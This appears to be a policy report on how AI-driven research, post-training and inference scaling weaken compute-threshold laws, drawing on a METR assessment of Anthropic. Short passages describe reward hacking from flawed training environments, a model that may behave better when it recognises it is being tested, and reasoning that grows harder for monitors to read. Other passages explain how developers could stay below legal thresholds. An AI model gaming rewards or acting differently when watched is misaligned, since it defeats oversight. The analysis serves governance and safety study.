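METR decided its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, the part of the report lawmakers would most need to judge how fast a compute threshold should move.

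### Twice the earlier pace

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Ho and colleagues' scale, it combines many benchmarks into a single score. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks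 than its competitors' models.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" therefore depends partly on evidence the public can't see. Most of the team agreed with it, and METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

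Including unreleased models made a large difference to METR's result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that their scores make it much harder to argue that capability jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and then went back to growing at its old rate. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue this. METR dated the models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Some had no other date because the company never released them. A regulator that relied on releases would have noticed the acceleration later, if at all.

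### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

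Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which both inputs matter:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, since 2^0.55 is about 1.46. Doubling both labour and compute makes progress twice as fast. Tadepalli's argument is compatible with METR's finding, because METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, not the compute used for experiments.

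The disagreement is partly about what to credit for the progress. If a company buys more compute because AI has given it more experiments worth running, one could reasonably credit the extra progress to either the AI or the compute. This choice matters little for a compute threshold, because neither the AI's labour nor the experiments add to the training total of the model that benefits.

### Why faster engineering produces smaller gains

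Anthropic's employees report much larger speed-ups than METR found in the models. In October, staff answering informal Slack polls estimated their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. Brinsa reports that METR gave these polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

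Code output is easier to count. The Decoder reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production systems. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's June report *When AI builds itself*, which gave this figure, cautioned that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. More code isn't always more useful, either. A March entry in METR's *Notes* describes a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

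Even if all the code were good, coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, a project that used to take 100 hours would take 56, so the researcher would be about 1.8 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours.

Researchers can gain more than this by changing what they work on. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times as much code implies that researchers' output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

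*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reasons in the other direction, from the doubled pace of progress back to how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. Cotra also works at METR but was not part of the assessment.

The first step is to separate algorithms from training compute, since both contribute to capability. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If training compute still supplies one unit, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the original progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

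The next step accounts for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, which is four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 times that employees reported, but it isn't strong confirmation, because the polls are weak evidence and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. For example, if Anthropic also tripled its experimental compute, three times the labour would triple algorithmic progress.

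Compute for experiments could still become a bottleneck. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of progress rules out the view that a compute shortage would prevent any large speed-up from better research labour, but not the view that the shortage will begin to matter later. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding.

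*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small trial by METR, measures engineering speed more directly. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps over working without AI. It also gave participants a clear goal, whereas researchers often have to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

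### AI models doing research alone

AI systems are already good at repeating other people's research. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later.

Original research is harder for AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Brinsa notes that METR mostly describes AI assisting people who still direct the research. A model can greatly help a researcher who chooses good ideas even if it can't choose them itself, so faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that its models could do the work unaided.

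In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three public measures for tracking this shift: the share of its AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the first measure, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of 2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. The most important parts of model training, where AI still contributes little on its own, may well be harder.

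Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, also includes a threshold for acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

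By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. Whether it has depends on the choice of baseline as well as on recent progress. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. A threshold based on the fastest earlier rate is harder to cross than one based on the average.

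### Research that no trigger counts

No law yet requires a company to adopt a threshold of this kind. Automating research doesn't by itself trigger any duty under the EU or state laws, because it is neither a training run above the compute threshold nor a release. It also doesn't change the company's revenue category, and it isn't an incident unless something goes wrong.

Suppose a company spends a year looking for a better training method. Its AI agents run 4,000 small training experiments of 5 × 10^22 operations each and use a trillion-parameter model to write ten trillion tokens of code and analysis. The company then trains one new model with the method the agents find.

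| Use of compute | Operations | Probably counts toward the new model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental training runs | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| Running the AI agents | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Final training run | 6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The project takes 2.8 × 10^26 operations, but the new model's total is only 6 × 10^25, so the model isn't a frontier model under SB 53. The experimental models don't qualify either, because they are separate models and each took less than 10^23 operations. That is under a thousandth of the California threshold, and below the level that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

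The new model's final run alone puts it above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If that run had taken only 6 × 10^24 operations, the research would matter more, because the duty to notify the Commission would depend on whether the Commission's exclusion for lessons "learnt by humans" extends to experiments run by AI.

California's summaries on internal use and the EU's Code of Practice cover part of this process, but only if the model doing the research is covered. The state laws don't require a company to report that its research has become twice as fast. The public learned about the acceleration at Anthropic because the company chose to let METR assess it.

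### If efficiency improved twice as fast

At a steady sixfold improvement a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. Suppose AI doubled that rate in logarithmic terms, so that two years of improvement happened in one. Efficiency would then improve 36-fold a year, since 6 × 6 is 36, and a tenfold fall would take:

log 10 / log 36 = 0.64 years, or about 7.7 months

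The result depends on both the original rate of improvement and the size of the acceleration:

| Acceleration | Tenfold fall if the original rate was sixfold a year | If it was threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 months | 25.2 months |
| 1.3 times | 11.9 months | 19.3 months |
| 2 times | 7.7 months | 12.6 months |
| 3 times | 5.1 months | 8.4 months |

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. In the 36-fold scenario, a capability that required 10^26 operations when the department reported in January 2027 would require 10^25 by late August and 2.8 × 10^24 by the next report. The information behind a report could also be out of date before the report appeared. The department stopped accepting comments for the first report at the end of May 2026, seven months before the deadline, and the requirement would fall about eightfold in that time.

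This is a scenario, not a measurement of how fast efficiency is improving now. METR's public estimate is about capability scores at one company, while the sixfold rate comes from models across the industry. If METR's central estimate is right and training compute didn't grow faster, Cotra's reasoning implies that Anthropic's algorithmic progress has more than doubled, so the scenario may be too slow for that company. Other developers may not be improving as fast, particularly if Anthropic keeps its methods secret. At the low end of METR's estimates, the tenfold fall would take about as long as a review cycle, or longer.

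The evidence justifies preparing for faster change, including by considering rules for automated research itself, but it does not justify writing a 36-fold annual improvement into law. California's timetable is a problem even at the old rate of sixfold a year. The wait for the next review can last up to a year, and changing the statute can take almost another year. Over that period, sixfold annual improvement would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by nearly 36-fold.

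## Reasoning models: large gains from training after the first stage

A company can also raise a model's capability by training it further after pretraining. Kaplan's December 2026 article has some of the clearest public evidence of how large the gains can be, because it compares the pretraining loss of Claude and OpenAI models with their capability scores. Several models had almost the same loss as their predecessors but scored far higher.

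### Same loss, higher scores

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, at the point when pretraining ends. For each token, researchers take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

loss = −average of log(probability of the correct next token)

Using natural logarithms, a model that typically gives the correct token a 40% chance has a loss of about 0.92. At 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so OpenAI's "log-perplexity" figures are losses. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the loss values themselves, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

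The capability scores are on AECI, the index METR used in its assessment. Epoch AI's public version of the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. 机器之心 reports these figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
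| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI improved on GPT-4o in two different ways. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the difference, because o3 also scores well above GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index (146.8 against 137.2), and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

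The 22 points reflect both training and extra inference compute. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their "high" reasoning settings. Reinforcement learning taught the models to use that extra compute well.

### How reinforcement learning builds on a base model

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works best on problems that a program can mark, such as a maths question with a known answer or a coding task with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem and writes out its working. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over thousands of repetitions, this strengthens habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working.

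Reinforcement learning works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a batch of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is under 2%, and the model will usually have nothing to learn from. Good pretraining therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model to make R1-Zero. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and AI policy writers at Google DeepMind.

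None of this improvement shows in the pretraining loss. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which would explain why the two have the same loss. Letting a model reason at length doesn't lower its loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

AI systems can now do some post-training themselves. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI agent tries to raise a small base model's score on a benchmark. In results published by March 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Human teams had reached 51.1% with the same base models. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached only 9.9% in September 2025, so the gap with human teams was closing quickly.

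### How much compute the gains took

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis. The early reasoning models didn't change this share much. Epoch AI thought that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. That training, together with longer reasoning when answering questions, raised the score from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI thought the same compute would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had used it for more pretraining.

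R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as training its base model. This estimate is firmer than the one for o1, because OpenAI has not published o1's compute or its base model.

Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the middle of both ranges, a developer that started with reasoning training at 10% of pretraining compute would use as much compute for one as for the other after about five months. Growth in reasoning training would then have to slow to about the growth rate of the developer's total training compute, unless it took compute from pretraining.

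Developers have published little about how far the share has risen since. Anthropic has disclosed, however, that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including post-training. Even if reinforcement learning made up half of that total, it used less than 5 × 10^25 operations for each of those models.

Reasoning models had a large effect on wider progress. The best score on Epoch AI's public index began rising almost twice as fast in about April 2024, roughly when they arrived. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, points out that the acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The later acceleration, which METR attributes mostly to AI doing research, could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic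 a year or so later. METR has its own doubts about AI's role in late 2025, so this explanation remains possible.

Pretraining has since become more important again. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), interprets OpenAI's loss curve as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Cotra and Denain, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much, so the same fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability.

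### Three rounds of training under each law

Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then runs three rounds of reinforcement learning on it with 10^25 operations each. Together the rounds raise its capability score by 22 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The company might run the rounds itself, or publish the base model's weights and let another company run them.

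| Stage | Model's total | Systemic-risk duties in the EU if the original developer runs it | The same duties if another company runs it | Frontier model under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| First round | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Second round | 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Third round | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes, if the rounds count together | No |

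EU law covers the original developer before the first round begins, because training the base model alone takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer stays covered as it improves the model.

After two rounds, another company has used exactly a third of the original compute, so under the EU's one-third test the company could release a much more capable model without being required to assess it. The third round takes the company over the limit if the European Commission adds the rounds together. Adding them seems the better reading, since a company could otherwise avoid the test by splitting one long training run into several short ones.

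The state laws count all three rounds, but they don't cover the model because its total of 9 × 10^25 operations is below their threshold of 10^26. A fourth round would bring the total to exactly 10^26, and the model still wouldn't be covered because the laws require more than that.

If the base had taken 8 × 10^25 operations, the same three rounds would have brought the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and made it a frontier model. But if the developer found a way to get the same gain from a fifth of the compute, the three rounds together would use 6 × 10^24 operations. The total would then be 8.6 × 10^25, and an equally capable model would fall outside the state laws.

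More generally, if reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pretraining, the total passes 10^26 only when the base model took more than:

10^26 / (1 + r)

If reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, roughly the upper estimate for o1, the base model must already have taken 9.1 × 10^25 operations for the total to reach 10^26. At R1-Zero's ratio of 0.2, the base needs 8.3 × 10^25. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, a base of just over 5 × 10^25 is enough. The counting rule therefore works best when post-training uses a lot of compute, and becomes less effective as methods need less.

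The EU's lower threshold has the same weakness for models trained with a tenth of the compute. If a base model takes 6 × 10^24 operations to train and three later rounds of training add 10^24 each, the total is 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The total may also leave out some of the compute behind reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives the example of the Chinese company Moonshot, which used AI models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The EU's rule on private synthetic data might cover that work, but the state laws don't mention it.

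### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limiting AI development by a measure other than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he published OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November and argued that companies should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

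These would be voluntary commitments. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had kept them.

A better pretraining method would lower the next model's loss even if training used no more operations, so a limit on loss would reflect the improvement, unlike a compute threshold.

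According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki also argues that loss condenses a wide range of abilities into one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. He argues that it can be an early sign of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and that companies can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

OpenAI's figures give an idea of where a limit might fall. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased November model had reached 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, so a limit at that level would take effect almost at once.

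### Kaplan's three objections

A limit based on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's explanation that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability "but not an upper bound". Kaplan still thinks loss is an excellent research tool, and he agrees that companies should avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

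Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. The study used 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula of this form:

capability score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain among models whose base models have the same loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that pace would remain if loss stopped falling. The figure may not hold for the leading closed models. It could also be too low under a loss limit, because companies would put more of their effort into post-training.

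Kaplan also objects that companies could easily manipulate the measure. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. Either could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, but a company that lowered its capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Compute is harder to manipulate for a similar reason, as Heim and Koessler argued.

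In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text, even if the model is very capable otherwise. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a legitimate choice or a way around the limit. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

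The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI development more dangerous, because companies would have a reason to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

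Kaplan supports this with misalignment scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same post-training process. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. The comparison also doesn't directly test the main claim, that heavier reinforcement learning is riskier. To show that, Anthropic would need to train copies of the same base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and compare the results.

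Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss fell, its models could complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human or automated monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects AI monitors to improve as well, and thinks limiting only pretraining would be more dangerous.

### Other measurements

Pachocki's proposal allows for part of this criticism, because the limits would depend on "other measurements" as well as perplexity. Larsen and colleagues also list progress outside pretraining among four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is therefore a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, which isn't quite what Pachocki proposed. A limit that also included a capability index could have stopped both models, GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its score.

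Pachocki also acknowledges that losses are hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text. The other two weaknesses are that a loss figure doesn't indicate any particular danger and that nobody knows how low loss can go; the four weaknesses don't include manipulation.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability index reflects gains from reinforcement learning, but only after the company has the more capable model.

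A limit based on loss or a capability score would not stop companies from discovering better methods and saving them for later. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend a pause in pretraining doing this. Larsen and colleagues warn that capability could then jump when the limit was relaxed or a company broke it. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit over none, but would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining algorithms.

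## Ten thousand agents on one problem: capability bought at the time of use

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid at rest speed up without limit in a finite time. They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form a computer could check.

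None of the agents' work counts toward a training threshold, because it was inference and didn't change the model they ran on. The work also didn't involve a release. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the model was not available to the public.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. The work probably took few operations compared with training. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of California's threshold. Reading files and messages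 would have added more.

The number of agents was only one reason for the success. The model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and still in training, and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version during the run. Staff also passed useful ideas between groups and gave the agents the solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. OpenAI hasn't published what one agent, or 10,000 agents running an older model, would have achieved. The case therefore shows what a very strong model can achieve with large amounts of inference, but not whether inference can make up for weaker training.

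### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects this to help most on tasks that need methodical reasoning or take people a long time. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord separates two effects of reinforcement learning on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The training raised the score by 6 percentage points when the length of reasoning was held fixed. Letting the model reason for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, at 30 times the cost per use.

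A developer can also run the same model many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. This works only if something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Taking the most common answer wouldn't help here, because the correct one is rare. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared majority voting with debate and other methods of combining answers. Using 20 times the compute raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 7.1 percentage points. Voting stopped helping sooner than methods in which models respond to each other.

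In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of organising up to 100 agents on 12 long tasks that a program could score. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and worked for 12 hours. On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, beat 100 agents working alone. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested that setup.

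The researchers explain this with a formula for the expected best score from N independent attempts:

expected best ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ is how much scores vary. An attempt can be one agent's work or one team's. Working together raises the average, while running several teams keeps some of the benefit of variation. Returns diminish as attempts are added, because a tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 raises the second term only from about 3.0σ to 3.7σ.

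Teams do less well on short questions. *PACE* (2026), a review of multi-agent research, found that teams beat repeated sampling in only 24% of 360 comparisons, though they could help when a task split into independent parts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: a message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. That argument assumes that one agent can hold and use the whole context, but no single agent could do that with 130 billion tokens of work. Teams did beat single agents on large software tasks, but *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that they cost three to seven times as much.

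### Replacing training with inference

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute lets a developer match a model trained with about 100 times as much compute. For most tasks, more inference than that brings little further gain. Mathematics and coding are exceptions because answers are often easy to check. In those fields, 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

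Suppose one company trains a small model with 4 × 10^24 operations, below the EU and state thresholds, and another trains a large model with 4 × 10^26, above all of them. The large model has ten times as many parameters, so each token costs ten times as much. By the estimate for most tasks, the small model needs 100 to 1,000 times its usual inference to match the large one. At Heim and Koessler's prices for training, and with an assumed cost of five cents for one ordinary attempt by the small model, the figures are:

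| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Training cost | $2.8 million | $280 million |
| One ordinary attempt | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| One task at the large model's usual level | $5–$50 | $0.50 |

The small model is a poor basis for a mass-market service, because each task costs 10 to 100 times as much as it would with the large model. But its developer saves $277 million on training, so the large model becomes cheaper overall only after between 5.6 million and 62 million tasks. Someone who needs a few hundred difficult tasks done, such as finding ways into particular computer networks, would pay much less by using the small model.

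Falling prices make this option available to more people. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, the $50 task would cost $5 after one year and 50 cents after two. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of weighting the data gave falls of 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

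Part of the decline comes from newer small models that need less inference, so a user may have to switch models to benefit. The large model also gets cheaper to run and remains the better choice for a popular service. But an attacker with a fixed dollar budget can buy more capability each year from models below the threshold.

### The 2026 evidence

Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. He examined whether inference would let developers get around such a limit. The analysis does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

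On GPQA Diamond, the science test, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla says that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference, but these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Token counts also overstate how much compute smaller models use, because those models do fewer operations per token.

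| Estimate | Increase in inference | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100–1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000–1,000,000 times | 1,000–10,000 times |
| Ord, recent models | 10 times | 3–10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | 14–25 times | 10 times |

These estimates agree fairly well for a small exchange, but Ord's figure and those of Pistillo and Villalobos come from the same 2023 analysis, so their agreement adds little evidence. Ruiloba Portilla's newer data shows that every generation of models stops improving beyond some number of reasoning tokens, though that number has generally risen over time. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

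Many of the training-compute figures are outsiders' estimates, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, the method behind the largest estimates for mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues tested that method, but with at most about 100 agents, far short of a 100,000-fold increase. Fifty agents working alone achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did. The claim that inference can replace a 1,000-fold increase in training therefore remains poorly tested on current models.

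Wang and colleagues did find a smaller effect, in which teams running the 27-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 4 of 8 tasks at the same cost. On one task, writing a machine-checkable mathematical proof, eight teams scored 52.0, while five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9 for the same money. This matters for the law because, by the rule of thumb for training compute, a 27-billion-parameter model stays below the EU threshold unless it trains on more than about 62 trillion tokens. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's best model, and the researchers did not run it in teams.

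In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives an example from an earlier generation of models. DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. Both models reason at length, so R1's success may owe as much to efficient training as to inference.

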